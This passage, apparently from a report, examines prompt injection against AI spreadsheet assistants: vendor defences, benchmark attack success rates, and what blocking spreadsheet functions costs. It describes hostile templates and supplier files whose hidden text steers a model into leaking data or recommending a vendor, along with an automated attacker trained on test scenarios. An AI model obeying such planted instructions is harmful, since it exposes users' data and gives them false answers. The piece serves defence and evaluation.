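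Microsoft prefers defenses that are guaranteed to work, where they are possible. After a researcher showed that images in a model's answers could be used to leak data, Microsoft blocked that method and looked for similar ones. It relies on the user's consent for risks that it can't sufficiently detect or reduce in other ways.

Administrators can also limit what Copilot reads by using data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which govern how software may handle sensitive content. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), Copilot has the same access as the person using it, so a successful attack on an executive could expose a great deal. Microsoft says that if a DLP rule covers a workbook's sensitivity label, Copilot can't summarise the file, generate content in it or chat about it. It also can't pull the file's contents into another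 document.

This reduces what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't stop Copilot from reading a hostile template, which is unlikely to have the company's label.

Two newer controls deal with email. Administrators can stop Copilot from processing messages from outside the organisation, but this setting is off by default. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a filter that quarantines messages in which it detects hidden instructions. Microsoft turns the filter on by default for some subscriptions and planned a general release for early September 2026. Neither control covers a template downloaded from a website.

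Google also uses fixed rules. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central system that controls which tools Gemini can use and in what combinations, cleans up web addresses, and sets when users must confirm an action. Google can update these rules faster than it can retrain a model, which helps when a new attack appears.

Gemini also checks files before using them and leaves out any that seem suspicious. Google says users then see the message "Some content was excluded for security reasons". This could make spreadsheet results inaccurate. For example, a user who asks for a total from four regional files could get the total for three, and couldn't tell from the message which file was missing.

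On its help page for ChatGPT in Excel and Google Sheets, OpenAI doesn't mention prompt injection, but it says administrators can control access to the add-in and the apps that connect to it. For some of these apps, developers are supposed to label each tool as read-only and non-destructive, and tools without labels may not appear in the spreadsheet. Filtering tools this way takes a decision away from the user, but it depends on accurate labels. OpenAI also describes automatic scanning for attacks, checks on links, and sandboxing across its products.

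### How often attacks succeed

The best comparable figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Its benchmark uses attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked against several models. The attacks include attempts to steal data, destroy it and make unauthorised payments.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results for Claude Fable 5.1. The table includes those results and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra.

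| Model and test | Defences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | OpenAI's safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1, 1,804 Gray Swan attacks | General filters, but none specific to prompt injection | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | The same general filters | 56.87% of attempts |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | Injection detector added | 12.80% of attempts |
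| Fable 5.1, web browsing | Injection detector and a filter on risky actions | 0% of attempts |

Astra's 8.5% is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0%. The gap between Astra and Fable is less certain because the two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different defences.

Google's post says training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no rate. Anthropic's system card lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark.

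The coding results depended heavily on the attacker. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, so it also uses an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Even with the injection detector on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Real attackers rarely get to practise on their target like this, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

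In the run without the detector, every successful attack worked against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Fable. When a request triggers Fable's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, the software can pass it to Opus 4.8, and this happened with about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack, so the filter had sent many requests to a model more vulnerable to these attacks.

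Models seem to be getting better quickly at resisting hostile instructions. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a computer through its screen without safeguards. By September, 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded in Anthropic's test of screen control, though the two tests may differ. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figure may already be out of date.

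None of these tests used a spreadsheet add-in. An add-in has its own tools and protections, and Claude's add-in lets users choose among several models, so its rate could be higher or lower than in these tests.

A low attack success rate can still matter when an attacker reaches many people. Fable's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.1% for a single attempt. If that rate applied to a hostile template that 1,000 people opened, about one attack would succeed on average. But the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because everyone would be opening the same text with the same model, so the template might fail everywhere or work in many offices at once.

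Neither Google nor OpenAI expects a complete fix. Gavish writes that this isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and Fortune (2025) quotes a similar statement from OpenAI. A product therefore needs protection for when the model follows the hidden text.

### What blocking costs

Few office workers would miss the functions CALL or FWRITE if they were blocked, because they come from a macro language that VBA replaced in the 1990s. Blocking outside data would disrupt more work, because people use it for share prices and exchange rates. An administrator could limit the disruption by approving a few known services and blocking the rest.

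Blocking INDIRECT is harder to justify. Many ordinary workbooks use it to let someone pick a month from a menu and see that month's figures. A ban would break those workbooks and prevent little harm, because INDIRECT doesn't send anything out by itself.

A product could also apply its restrictions only to formulas that the model writes. The workbook's existing formulas would keep working, and a person who needed a blocked function could type it in. The idea would then be their own, unless they pasted in something a chatbot had suggested.

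Broader blocks have greater drawbacks. A rule that turns Copilot off in every confidential workbook also turns it off for the finance staff who may need it most. Some may copy the data into an unlabelled file to get help, which would leave the data less protected than before.

For actions that send data out or run other software, blocking by default seems better than asking the user for approval. The user can't see instructions hidden in the file and may not understand the function, so their approval is weak evidence that the action is safe. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion about macros. For years, people could run a downloaded macro by clicking a button on a warning bar, but in 2022 Office began to block macros in files from the internet by default.

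Blocking risky functions doesn't stop an attack that changes only the model's answer. Suppose a buyer asks which of three suppliers is cheapest, and one supplier's file contains hidden text telling the model to recommend that supplier. The model can give the wrong name without using a risky function or sending data out of the workbook. ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* tested this kind of comparison with agents based on Claude and GPT models. The buyer can protect against this attack by comparing the prices directly, which is easy with three suppliers but slow with thirty.
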